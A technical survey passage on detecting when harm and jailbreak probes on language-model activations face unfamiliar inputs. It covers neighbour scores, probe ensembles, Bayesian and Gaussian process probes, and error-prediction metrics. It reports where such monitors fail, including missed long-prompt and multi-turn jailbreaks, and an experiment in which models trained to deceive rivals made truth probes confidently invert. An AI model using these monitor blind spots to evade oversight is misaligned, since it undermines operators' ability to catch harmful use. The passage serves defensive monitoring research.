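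The same work directly compares this approach with a density fit. The researchers fitted both kinds of detector to 414 benign prompts, using activations from LLaVA, a model that accepts images as well as text, and measured how well each separated jailbreaks from other prompts in the same benign collection. A score based on the three nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 0.964, and the Mahalanobis distance had 0.994. With activations from FLAVA, another image-and-text model, the figures were 0.887 and 0.977. Dropping the Gaussian assumption evidently doesn't guarantee a better detector, although Johnston and colleagues found a small advantage for the local outlier factor, which also uses neighbours.

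### Checking a prediction against its neighbours

A plain distance score ignores what the probe predicted. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, introduced the trust score, which measures whether a classifier agrees with the labels of nearby training examples:

trust score = distance to the nearest example of any other class / distance to the nearest example of the predicted class

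A score above 1 means the input is closer to the class the probe chose, and a score below 1 means it is closer to another class.

Suppose the training set in the toy example also contains a few benign security questions near (2, 3), too few to change the probe's weights. For the two inputs in the table, the closest benign examples are at (0, 0) and (2, 3) respectively, and the closest harmful ones are at (2, −1) and (2, 1). The distances are between unnormalised vectors, because scaling a two-dimensional vector to length 1 would leave only its angle.

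| Input | Probe score | Distance to nearest benign example | Distance to nearest harmful example | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1.5) | 0.88 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| (2, 3.5) | 0.88 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.2 |

The probe predicts harm for both inputs with the same confidence, and both are 0.5 from the nearest training example, so only the trust score distinguishes them. The input (2, 3.5) is next to a benign security question, which suggests that the probe is wrong about it.

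The trust score is less informative far from the training data. Suppose the nearest example of the predicted class is 8 away, and an example of the other class lies 2 from that example. The other class is then at most 10 away, so the trust score is at most 10/8, or 1.25. An input far from all the examples therefore tends to score close to 1, as does a familiar input halfway between the classes. Recording the plain distance as well lets an operator tell these cases apart.

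Jiang and colleagues report that the trust score consistently identified correct and incorrect predictions better than the classifier's own confidence did. They also prove that, under mild assumptions about the data, a classifier with a high trust score on an input probably agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best possible one for the population that produced the training data. The guarantee is therefore of limited use if activations relate to labels differently in live traffic. For example, the security students' questions at (1, 0) would have mostly harmful neighbours in the training data, so the trust score would be high even though the probe was wrong.

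The later *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) uses a classifier and its labelled training data to score whether a given prediction is right. Its method combines information from an adaptively chosen neighbourhood.

### Similarity-Distance-Magnitude activations

*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (Schmaltz, 2025) combines distance, neighbours' labels and a classifier's confidence in a single output. The classifier is a small probe trained on a frozen language model's final-layer activations, though the experiments use it to detect sentiment and false statements, not harm. The probe compresses each activation to 1,000 numbers, then computes a score z for each class. All distances are between these compressed vectors.

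Similarity, written q, is the number of nearest training examples that support the prediction for a new input. An example supports the prediction if its true label matches the prediction and the classifier classified the example correctly. The method counts outward from the nearest example and stops at the first one that doesn't support the prediction. If the first three examples support it and the fourth doesn't, q is 3, even if the next hundred do. In the toy example, q is 0 for the input (2, 3.5), because its nearest neighbour is benign and the probe predicts harm.

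The distance score d measures how close an input is to its nearest training example, relative to a held-out calibration set. For each true class, the method computes the share of calibration examples that are further from their nearest training example than the input is from its own, and d is the smallest of these shares. A value near 1 means the input is unusually close to the training data, and 0 means that, for at least one class, it is further away than every calibration example. The method leaves out calibration examples with q = 0 because Schmaltz treats them as effectively OOD.

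Magnitude is the class score z, as in an ordinary classifier. The output for class i is

output = (2 + q)^(d·zᵢ) / sum over all classes c of (2 + q)^(d·z_c)

With two classes, this simplifies to

output for the predicted class = sigmoid(d × ln(2 + q) × m)

where m is the predicted class's score minus the other's. An ordinary probe computes sigmoid(m), so the method multiplies the usual margin by a factor that depends on the neighbours. The table shows the effect for m = 2, which gives 0.88 in an ordinary probe.

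| Similarity q | Distance value d | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.8 | 0.998 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.50 |

An input further from the training data than every calibration example gets an output of 0.50, however large the margin. Having no supporting neighbours (q = 0) has a weaker effect. If d = 0.8, a margin of 20 then still produces an output of 0.99998.

Schmaltz therefore adds a rule for which predictions to accept, called the high-reliability region. It uses an adjusted similarity:

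q′ = the smaller of q and (2 + q)^output

An input with no supporting neighbours has q′ = 0 and can never be in the region. The operator chooses a target accuracy, 95% in the main experiments, and the method searches the calibration set for the lowest acceptable value of q′. At each candidate value, it keeps only the examples with at least that q′. It then sets an output threshold for each true class at the value that 95% of the remaining examples in that class reach for their correct label. The search stops when the threshold is at least 0.95 for every class. The method rejects a new prediction unless its q′ reaches the chosen value and its output reaches the threshold for the predicted class.

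For movie reviews and the language model Phi-3.5, the search found a minimum q′ of 52.2, so a review needed at least 53 consecutive supporting neighbours to be accepted. If no value satisfies the condition, the method rejects every input. This happened with Mixtral 8x7B on factual statements, even though the classifier was 91% accurate on the calibration set.

Schmaltz tested the method on familiar and shifted data. The sentiment classifier was trained on movie reviews and tested on social media posts, which differ in topic, style and length. The other classifier was trained on true and false statements written from templates and tested on 245 statements generated by a language model. The table compares the high-reliability region with a similar classifier that accepts any prediction whose ordinary output is at least 0.95.

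| Test data | Language model | Ordinary output: accepted | Accuracy | High-reliability region: accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews (familiar) | Phi-3.5 | 84% | 99% | 68% | 99% |
| Movie reviews (familiar) | Mixtral | 87% | 99% | 74% | 99% |
| Social media posts | Phi-3.5 | 9% | 85% | 1% | 100% |
| Social media posts | Mixtral | 10% | 87% | about 2% | 95% |
| Generated statements | Phi-3.5 | 41% | 87% | 12% | 100% |
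| Generated statements | Mixtral | 42% | 89% | 0% | – |

On familiar data, both rules exceed the 95% target, and the region accepts fewer inputs. On shifted data, only the region meets the target. The ordinary rule also failed seriously with Phi-3.5, which its averages don't show. It correctly classified only 40% of the false statements it accepted and confidently called the rest true. The region avoided this by accepting no false statements. It accepted only 12% of the statements, or about 30.

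When Schmaltz lowered the target to 94% for Mixtral, 19% of the generated statements fell within the region, and predictions on them were 96% accurate. But only 80% of the roughly ten "false" predictions were correct, so the target isn't guaranteed under shift and needs to be checked.

The region also rejects many correct predictions. Without any rejection, Schmaltz's classifier was right on 88% of the social media posts with Phi-3.5 and 77% with Mixtral, but the region rejected about 98 to 99% of these unfamiliar posts. Requiring an output of at least 0.95, without the condition on q′, accepted 2% of posts with Phi-3.5 and 8% with Mixtral, and the accepted predictions were 99% and 97% accurate, respectively. The new formula alone therefore accounts for much of the improvement over the ordinary rule.

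In a more extreme test, Schmaltz shuffled the words of the movie reviews, which made them clearly OOD. With Phi-3.5, the region accepted fewer than 1% of the shuffled reviews. The ordinary rule accepted about 25% and was right on 97% of those, presumably because words like "terrible" indicate sentiment in any order.

The method lets an operator add labelled examples after training. If a harm probe used this method, newly labelled Indonesian requests could change q and d for similar inputs without changing the probe's weights or predictions. A reviewer could also look at the neighbours to see why the method accepted or rejected an input. Schmaltz acknowledges that no method can stay calibrated under every shift, and that handling a change in the correct labels requires information from outside the method.

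### Two neighbour-based jailbreak detectors

Researchers have also used neighbours to detect jailbreaks directly. The two detectors below classify prompts and do not detect when a separate probe is wrong, so they are only indirect evidence about OOD scores for harm probes.

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* presents a method that addresses a weakness of detectors fitted only to benign data. The researchers tested one such detector, JailDAM, after adding benign prompts from unfamiliar domains, such as questions about medical images. AUROC fell from 0.913 to 0.706. Recall fell only from 97.6% to 94.5%, but precision fell from 94.9% to 56.9% because the detector flagged many of the unfamiliar benign prompts as attacks.

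Their solution is to store malicious examples too. The detector takes the last token's activation at a middle layer, compresses it with a small trained network, and scales it to length 1. The score is

distance to the 50th-nearest benign example − distance to the 50th-nearest malicious example

so a higher score means the prompt looks more malicious. An input equally far from both groups scores 0, whether it is close to them or very far away. The subtraction is meant to stop unfamiliarity alone from counting as malice, but it also means that the score can't serve as an OOD score.

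The researchers trained the detector on about 2,000 prompts and tested it on a mix that included a type of jailbreak absent from training. The table gives averages over 20 runs at the layer with the best AUROC for each method and model. The Mahalanobis version subtracts distances to fitted Gaussians instead of distances to neighbours.

| Model | Version | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
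| LLaVA | Neighbours | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| LLaVA | Mahalanobis | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Neighbours | 0.963 | 96.1% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Mahalanobis | 0.981 | 98.2% | 24.2% |

JailDAM had an AUROC of 0.789 on the same benchmark. Adding a second model trained on malicious prompts raised this to 0.915, so malicious examples help even without the language model's activations. The false-positive rates are far too high for a monitor with a 1% target. The high AUROCs suggest that a stricter threshold could keep much of the recall, but results varied between runs. The neighbour version's false-positive rate on LLaVA had a standard deviation of 6.1 points, which the researchers attribute to training a network with about a million parameters on so few prompts.

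Both versions failed on multi-turn jailbreaks when training contained no examples of them. Adding only five to ten examples greatly improved detection, so the method can adapt quickly to a new kind of attack once someone has found and labelled a few cases. It adds little running time. On LLaVA, the neighbour search took 0.6% as long as the model's own processing of the prompt, and the whole detector took about 4%.

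Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, store activations from every layer for 800 benign prompts and 800 openly harmful requests, with no jailbreaks among them. At each layer, their detector ranks all 1,600 examples by distance from a new prompt, nearest first, and averages the ranks of the ten nearest benign examples. If the ten nearest examples are all benign, the average is 5.5. If 30 harmful examples come first, followed by ten benign ones, the average is 35.5.

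These averages form a sequence with one number per layer. Benign prompts should stay near other benign prompts at every layer, while jailbreaks tend to move between harmful and benign neighbours from layer to layer. An isolation forest, an outlier detector trained on benign sequences, flags unusual sequences. Because positions don't include absolute distance, a prompt far from all 1,600 examples can still produce an ordinary sequence if the closest examples happen to be benign.

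Across ten kinds of jailbreak, average AUROC ranged from 0.923 to 0.953 on four language models. Zhang and colleagues also tested benign prompts with harmful-sounding words, such as a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods. They set each detector's threshold for a false-positive rate of about 5% on ordinary benign prompts. At that threshold, their detector caught 95% of jailbreaks made by one well-known attack and flagged 2% of the harmful-sounding benign prompts. Seven other detectors flagged between 3% and 55% of the harmful-sounding prompts.

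The 2% figure is less impressive because a quarter of the benign reference examples were harmful-sounding prompts from OR-Bench, which also supplied the test prompts. Zhang and colleagues respond that adding such prompts to the other detectors' training data didn't close the gap. False alarms fell for all seven, but recall also fell for six of them. This suggests that the sequence of neighbours itself helps. But the comparison doesn't include their detector without the OR-Bench examples, so it doesn't show how the detector would handle a kind of harmful-sounding prompt missing from its reference set.

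## Measuring disagreement among probes

Density estimates and neighbour distances compare a new activation with the training activations. Another approach is to train several probes for the same task and use their disagreement about an input as its OOD score. Many different weight vectors can fit the training data almost equally well but give very different scores to inputs unlike that data.

In the toy example, the probe has w = (1, 0). Two alternative probes, with w = (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3), each have an AUROC of 0.997 on the training population, compared with 0.998 for the original. All three give a typical benign input at (−2, 0) a score of 0.12. At (−2, 10), their scores are 0.12, 0.73 and 0.007. The spread of these three scores indicates that the input is unusual, which the original probe's score alone does not.

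### Why new random seeds don't help

With neural networks, the simplest way to build such a group, called an ensemble, is to train the same network several times with different random seeds. The seed determines the starting weights and the order in which training uses the examples. This doesn't work for a regularised logistic probe, whose training minimises

loss = sum over examples of −log(probability given to the correct label) + (λ/2) × |w|²

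The second term is the regularisation, a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. The first term is convex, so it has no separate valleys where training could get stuck. Because the penalty curves upward in every direction, the total has exactly one minimum. Every training run that finishes ends there, whatever its seed. Five seeds therefore produce five identical probes, with zero disagreement on every input, including (−2, 10).

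Seeds can matter for more complex probes, such as the attention probes that Kramár and colleagues tested, because their loss can have several minima. They can also matter for a linear probe trained without the penalty. Plain gradient descent changes w only along combinations of the training activations, so the random starting weights never change in directions orthogonal to all of those activations. Probes with different seeds then disagree about inputs whose activations have components in those directions.

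### Where real differences come from

Resampling is the most common way to make the probes differ. In a bootstrap, the designer draws n examples at random, with replacement, from the n training examples and trains a probe on them. Each sample leaves out a different set of about 37% of the original examples, so each probe has slightly different weights.

Regularisation limits this method too. The penalty sets a probe's weight to zero in any direction in which every training activation is zero, and resampling doesn't change that. If the toy activations had a third coordinate that was always 0 in training, every bootstrapped probe would ignore it and give (−2, 0, 10) a score of 0.12. Penalising the distance of each probe's weights from a different random vector, instead of from zero, would make the probes disagree on such inputs.

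Probes trained on different datasets can differ by more than random error in their weights. If one dataset contains only questions and another only commands, the probes may learn different rules. The conditions under which the language model produces the activations also matter. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes for deception, not harm. The design of the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, much more than the training data, the layer or the method of pooling tokens did. Choosing the single best probe raised AUROC by only 0.032, but choosing the best one for each type of deception with hindsight raised it by 0.108, so different probes worked best for different types.

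Probes with different architectures can disagree strongly on unfamiliar formats. In Kramár and colleagues' experiment, the averaging linear probe missed almost all the long-prompt attacks and the moving-average probe caught almost all of them, so the two must have disagreed on at least 97.4% of these attacks. An operator running both would have learned, without labels, that at least one was failing on long prompts.

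Probes at different layers are also likely to disagree, but not always because an input is unfamiliar. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examines two harm probes on the same language model. The middle-layer probe separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.933. The early-layer probe's AUROC on the same task was only 0.643, but it separated two harmless collections of text from each other with an AUROC of 0.866, so it was largely a topic detector. A probe that detects harm and one that detects topic can disagree even about familiar inputs.

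The same problem arises when probes are trained to detect different things. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trains a separate probe for each kind of harm and uses the highest score as the overall score. A request for bomb instructions should get a high score from a weapons probe and a low one from a fraud probe. The ensemble may detect harm well, but disagreement among its probes doesn't mean that a request is unfamiliar.

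### Training probes to differ

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, proposed a more direct method, DivDis, which trains several classifiers to fit the labelled data while making different predictions on unlabelled data from the new population. Their example is a set of photographs in which cows always stand on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that relies on the animal and one that relies on the background fit these photographs equally well, but disagree about a cow in a desert.

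DivDis uses one neural network with several output heads, each of which is a separate classifier. The training loss has three parts:

loss = errors on labelled data + λ₁ × dependence between heads + λ₂ × departure from expected label proportions

The second part is the mutual information between each pair of heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, which is zero when the predictions are statistically independent. Rewarding opposite predictions would not work as well, because a head could reverse another head's answers while using the same feature. The third part discourages trivial solutions, such as a head that gives every unlabelled input the same label. After training, a person labels a few of the inputs on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head that gets the most right.

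Lee, Yao and Finn tested this on bird photographs. In the training set, waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds over land. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Two independently trained networks reached 34.8%, and using labels to choose the better one raised this only to 36.0%. DivDis, with two heads, reached 82.4%. Both independent networks had apparently learned to classify by background.

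For a harm probe, the heads could be linear probes on frozen activations, recent traffic could be the unlabelled data, and reviewers could label the requests with the most disagreement. If half the training set but only one in 1,000 live requests is harmful, using the training set's label proportions would push every head to classify about half the traffic as harmful. The amount of disagreement also depends on λ₁, so an operator would need held-out familiar traffic to judge what amount is unusual. Lee, Yao and Finn measured the accuracy of the chosen head, not how well disagreement identifies unfamiliar inputs.

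*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that the gains depend heavily on how often the misleading feature matches the true label in the unlabelled data. It compared DivDis with D-BAT, which trains models one after another to disagree with earlier ones. DivDis worked best when the feature matched the label half the time, and D-BAT when it never did. Moving away from a method's best setting lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. If the feature always matches the label in the unlabelled data, neither method can separate them.

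The choice of network mattered nearly as much, and the second-best choice scored up to 20 points lower. Training more than two models did not meaningfully improve results. Benoit and colleagues also proved that a large set of models can be diverse, with each pair agreeing on at most half the new inputs, even when none is more than 50% accurate. They worked mainly with images, but the proof applies to any binary classifier flexible enough to label the new inputs in any way. A designer therefore needs probes that differ in plausible ways.

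### Separating ambiguity from disagreement

An average score of 0.5 can mean that every probe is unsure or that half the probes are confident of harm and half are confident of the opposite. Entropy can tell these cases apart. The entropy of a probability p, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

It is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0 at p = 0 or 1. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the average output, and it splits into two parts:

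H(average of the outputs) = average of H(each output) + disagreement

The first part estimates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the inputs themselves and remains even if one knows which probe is right. The second part is the mutual information between the label and the choice of probe. It estimates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little relevant training data. The terms need checking in each paper, because *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that two earlier methods for language models swap the two terms.

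Suppose five probes return 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. Their average is 0.5, so total uncertainty is 1 bit. The entropy of 0.1 and of 0.9 is 0.469 bits, and the entropy of 0.5 is 1 bit, so the average entropy is (4 × 0.469 + 1)/5 = 0.575 bits. The remaining 0.425 bits are disagreement.

| Outputs of five probes | Total uncertainty | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 | 1 | 0.575 | 0.425 |
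| 0.5 from every probe | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.95 from every probe | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0 |

The last row is the same whether the input is harmful or harmless, so it can't be used to tell whether five probes that confidently agree are all right or all wrong.

Measuring disagreement between probabilities can also hide differences between the scores, the values of w·h + b before the sigmoid. Suppose three toy probes have weights of 0.8, 1 and 1.2 on the first axis. At (2, 0), their scores are 1.6, 2 and 2.4, and the disagreement is 0.008 bits. At (8, 0), the scores are 6.4, 8 and 9.6, which are four times as far apart, but the sigmoid turns them all into probabilities above 0.998. The disagreement falls to 0.0005 bits, so the more unusual input appears less doubtful. Measuring the variance of the scores instead avoids this problem.

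### The Bayesian linear case

For a linear model, a designer can calculate the variance of the score over all plausible weight vectors without training an ensemble. Bayesian linear regression starts with a prior, a distribution over weights that doesn't depend on the data. Suppose the prior for each weight is normal with mean 0 and variance τ², and each label equals w·h plus random noise with variance σ². Let X be a table with one training activation per row, and y the list of labels. After seeing the data, the log-probability of w is, apart from a constant,

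−|y − Xw|² / (2σ²) − |w|² / (2τ²)

This expression is quadratic in w, so the updated distribution, called the posterior, is Gaussian. The covariance of a Gaussian is the inverse of how sharply its log-probability curves. Here the curvature is XᵀX/σ² + I/τ², where I is the identity matrix, so with λ = σ²/τ²,

covariance of w = σ² (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹

The score of a new activation h is w·h, so its variance is

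variance of the score = σ² hᵀ (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ h

Plausible weight vectors therefore disagree most along directions in which the training activations vary least. If no training activation has a component along a direction, the data provides no information about the weights along it, and their variance stays at its prior value. Bootstrapped probes do not capture this uncertainty.

The formula is closely related to the Mahalanobis distance. If the designer subtracts the training mean from every activation, XᵀX equals n times the covariance Σ of the n training activations. With many examples and a small λ,

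variance of the score ≈ σ² hᵀ (nΣ)⁻¹ h = σ² D² / n

Here D is the Mahalanobis distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data, harmful and benign together. Ranking inputs by disagreement is then the same as ranking them by D, and λ acts like the small constant that designers add to the diagonal of Σ. In the toy example, D² is 400.8 at (−2, 10), 12.8 at (8, 0) and 0.8 at the centre of either class.

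For a given σ², the formula doesn't use the training labels, so a region with conflicting labels gets the same variance as one with consistent labels. The security students' questions at (1, 0) have a D² of only 0.2, which makes them look more familiar than a typical training example. The variance also falls as n grows, so ten times as much data from the same two classes would cut it to a tenth everywhere, including at (−2, 10), even though the new data would contain nothing like that input. The calculation assumes that one linear rule holds everywhere, so it measures uncertainty about the weights but not about whether the rule still applies far from the training data.

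A logistic probe has no exact formula of this kind. The usual substitute is the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the most probable weights. It gives

variance of the score ≈ hᵀ (XᵀSX + λI)⁻¹ h

where S is a diagonal table that gives each training example the weight p(1 − p), and λ is the penalty strength from the training loss. There is no σ², because p itself determines how random the label is. An example with p = 0.5 has a weight of 0.25, one with p = 0.88 has about 0.105, and one with p = 0.9997 has about 0.0003. Examples near the boundary provide the most information about the weights because a small change in w changes their predictions most.

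Averaging the probe's output over this distribution moves it towards 0.5. If the score is z and its variance is v, the average is approximately

sigmoid(z / √(1 + πv/8))

The table shows the results of these formulas for the toy probe, trained on 1,000 examples, half from each class, with a negligible penalty. The calculation includes uncertainty about the constant b.

| Input | Ordinary output | Standard deviation of the score | Averaged output |
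|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0), typical benign | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| (1, 0), typical student question | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| (8, 0), far beyond the harmful class | 0.9997 | 0.45 | 0.9995 |
| (−2, 10), far away on the second axis | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.21 |

The standard deviation clearly identifies (−2, 10) as unusual, while the averaged output of 0.21 still looks like a fairly confident benign prediction. An operator should therefore record the variance separately. Computing the variance for an activation with 4,096 numbers takes about 17 million multiplications, compared with about 20,000 for an ensemble of five linear probes. Both are far fewer than the billions a large language model needs for each token.

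### Gaussian process probes

*Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) introduces a Bayesian probe that measures ambiguity and lack of knowledge separately. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in which similar inputs tend to have similar values. In GPP, each function maps an activation to the probability that its label is positive.

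Under the prior used in the experiments, probabilities near 0 or 1 are the most likely for every activation. A labelled example shifts the distribution at its own activation towards the observed label, and shifts the distributions at similar activations less. Similarity is close to the cosine of the angle between two activations, after adding a constant coordinate of 1 to each. This choice makes the functions linear in the rescaled activations before the sigmoid. The posterior of the score has an exact formula under the method's approximations, so there is no training loop.

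The method reports three numbers for each input. Judged probability is the average of the possible probabilities. Alea is the average entropy of the label, which is the ambiguity term from the previous split. Episteme is the negative entropy of the distribution over possible probabilities. It measures how concentrated that distribution is, so a low value means too little evidence. Episteme is related to the mutual information but not equal to it.

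Wang, Ku and colleagues illustrate the difference with olives. Only about 60% of people say that an olive is a fruit, because the category is vague. Someone who sees an olive in a martini glass and learns that it is a "blicket" can't be sure whether an olive on a tree is also a blicket, because they have seen only one example. For "fruit", the probe gave a judged probability of 57%, an episteme of 2.3 and an alea of 0.63, close to the maximum of 0.69. For "blicket", it gave 91%, with an episteme of only 0.49, which means that little evidence supports the 91%. Alea was also low, at 0.22, because the prior gives more weight to clear-cut labels. Alea is therefore meaningful only when episteme is high.

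The researchers tested this separation on computer-generated images of coloured shapes. They randomly changed some positive labels to negative, so that the correct probability of a positive label was 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They then compared the Gaussian process probe with an ensemble of 100 bootstrapped linear probes. The Gaussian process probe's judged probabilities correlated much better with the correct ones than the ensemble's did. When the correct probability was 0.5, the ensemble still gave individual images probabilities near 0 or 1, while the Gaussian process probe moved towards 0.5 as it received more examples.

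For OOD detection, they used the variance of the score before the sigmoid. On the coloured shapes and on ten tasks with photographs, such as telling dogs from snakes, the probe had to distinguish familiar images from random noise. It performed about as well as the best alternative on each task, though it wasn't always the best. The alternatives included Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and the bootstrap ensemble. Random noise is an easy kind of unfamiliar input to detect, and none of the tests used a language model, so the results are weak evidence about how the method would handle a benign security question that resembles an attack.

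Wang, Ku and colleagues note that their variance formula closely resembles the Mahalanobis distance. They suggest that the Mahalanobis detector did worse partly because it had fewer examples than dimensions. Their similarity measure largely ignores an activation's length, so it has the same weakness as rescaling every vector to length 1. In the toy example, with the added coordinate, the cosine between (8, 0) and (2, 0) is 0.94. The cosine between (−2, 10) and (−2, 0) is only 0.22, so the method should recognise (−2, 10) as unfamiliar.

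### A test on language models' answers

In *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) used Bayesian linear models to predict whether a language model's answers were correct, mainly on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. They didn't measure disagreement about harm.

For each layer, the method fitted Bayesian linear models that predict how the activation changes from the previous layer. One set of models was fitted to questions the language model had answered correctly, and the other to questions it had got wrong. For a new question, the method computed how much more likely the observed changes were under the first set than under the second. A logistic regression then combined these numbers to predict whether the answer was correct. The posteriors were used only to compute the classifier's inputs, and the spread of plausible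 weights was not used as an OOD score.

The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether an answer is correct. Each of the last three columns combines the named features with the language model's confidence (the probability it assigns to its answer). The Bayesian and non-Bayesian columns give the score of the best variant for each model.

| Language model | Own confidence | Raw activations | Bayesian | Non-Bayesian |
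|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.809 | 0.811 | 0.812 | 0.812 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.650 | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.830 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.791 | 0.795 | 0.796 | 0.797 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.743 | 0.769 | 0.770 | 0.773 |

The Bayesian features gave a statistically significant improvement over confidence alone for three of the four models, with a large gain for Qwen. But a simple classifier on raw activations did almost as well, and the best non-Bayesian variants did at least as well. The Bayesian treatment therefore adds little, although the activations clearly contain information about whether an answer is right. Dakhmouche and colleagues trained and tested the final classifier on different parts of the same MMLU test set, so the results don't show whether the method works on unfamiliar questions.

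### When every probe makes the same mistake

Disagreement has an exact relation to error. Let y be 1 for a harmful input and 0 for a harmless one. For any group of probes,

average of (output − y)² = (average output − y)² + variance of the outputs

The outputs 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 have a variance of 0.128, so the probes' average squared error is at least 0.128 whichever label is correct. Strong disagreement proves that some probes are wrong, but probes can also agree and still have a large error. If five probes all give a harmless request a score of 0.95, the variance is zero and the average squared error is 0.90.

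Probes are likely to agree in this way when they share a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training but not elsewhere. For example, bootstrapped versions of Wang, Wei and colleagues' classifiers would probably all have relied on sentence form, because every resample would contain the same link between form and label.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how complete the failure can be, using probes for truth instead of harm. In a simple game, a language model knows a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should tell the truth to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival. The true bit and the answer the model should give always match in conversations with allies and always differ in conversations with rivals, so a probe trained only on ally conversations can't learn whether its label means the true bit or the answer.

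Jayabahu trained three copies of Gemma-2-9B with different seeds, rewarding them for deceiving rivals, and fitted a truth probe to each copy's conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, the probes' average AUROC at the final layer was 0.006, with a standard deviation of 0.005, so all three almost perfectly reversed the truth. An ensemble of probes like these would agree confidently on the wrong bit. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000, so the activations still contained the true bit. But those probes had about twice as many training examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the two meanings.

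In another experiment, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B various system prompts telling it to deceive rivals, and fitted one truth probe under a reference prompt and another under each variant. For one variant, both probes were 100% accurate on held-out conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, their AUROCs were 0.986 and 0.080. Running both probes on the same activations would have revealed the conflict with almost no extra computation, though not which probe was right.

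Neither experiment involved real traffic, and the main game states the secret bit in the prompt. But the contrast suggests that members of an ensemble should differ in the conditions that might create a shortcut, such as system prompts, writing styles and data sources. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that deception probes trained only on neutral pairs of honest and deceptive text learned shortcuts that failed after trivial changes in wording. Adding versions in four writing styles produced probes that worked on unseen styles. If a designer already knows which feature might mislead the probes, varying it in every probe's training data is safer than hoping the probes will disagree. An ensemble of five guard models, covered in a later section, gives another reason not to rely on disagreement.

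## Does an OOD score predict the probe's errors?

An OOD score is most useful if the inputs it ranks as unfamiliar are also the ones the probe gets wrong. An input can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the probe can be right or wrong about it, which gives four cases.

| | Probe right | Probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | An ordinary request for a phishing email, flagged | A student's harmless security question, flagged because its activation lies among harmful ones |
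| Unfamiliar input | An engineer's pasted server log, passed as benign | An attack buried in thousands of lines of code, passed as benign |

An OOD score separates unfamiliar requests from familiar ones, but an operator wants to know which requests the probe gets wrong. Suppose a probe handles 10,000 requests, 500 of them unfamiliar, and misclassifies 2% of the familiar requests and 20% of the unfamiliar ones. It makes 190 + 100 = 290 errors. A perfect OOD detector would set aside all 500 unfamiliar requests, including 400 that the probe classified correctly, and would leave the 190 errors on familiar requests in place. The error rate would fall only from 2.9% to 2.0% among the remaining requests, and the detector's AUROC for predicting errors would be 0.65.

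### Measuring how well a score finds errors

To test whether a score predicts errors, researchers rank the inputs by score, set aside the most doubtful ones, and measure the error rate among the rest. This error rate is called risk, and the share of inputs kept is called coverage. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on the trade-off between a classifier making errors and declining to answer.

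Suppose a probe makes 10 errors on 100 inputs, and the operator sets aside the 20 with the highest OOD scores. If those 20 include 2 of the errors, 8 remain among the other 80 inputs and the error rate is still 10%, the same as the average result of setting aside 20 inputs at random. If they include 8 of the errors, the rate falls to 2.5%. If they include none, it rises to 12.5%.

The prediction-rejection ratio summarises performance over every possible number of inputs set aside:

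ratio = (AUC of the score − AUC of random) / (AUC of an oracle − AUC of random)

AUC here is the area under the curve of accuracy on the kept inputs against the share of inputs set aside. The oracle is an ideal score that ranks every error above every correct decision. A ratio of 1 means the score matches the oracle, 0 means it matches chance, and a negative ratio means it does worse than chance.

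In the example, random choice keeps accuracy at 0.90 throughout, so its area is 0.90. The oracle removes all 10 errors first and has an area of 0.995. The score that catches 8 errors has an area of 0.967 and a ratio of about 0.71 if those errors are evenly spaced among the 20 inputs set aside and the other 2 are evenly spaced among the 80 kept.

Both measures count all errors equally, which can be misleading for a harm probe. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a probe with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate makes about 100 false alarms and misses one attack in every 10,000 requests. A score could have a high ratio even if it flagged only the false alarms and none of the missed attacks, so an operator should measure the two kinds of error separately.

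### The case against OOD detection

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that most OOD scores are unsuited even to detecting unfamiliar inputs. It mainly criticizes scores computed from a classifier trained only on familiar classes. These scores measure whether an input's features are far from the training features, or whether the classifier is unsure of the label, rather than whether the input came from a different distribution.

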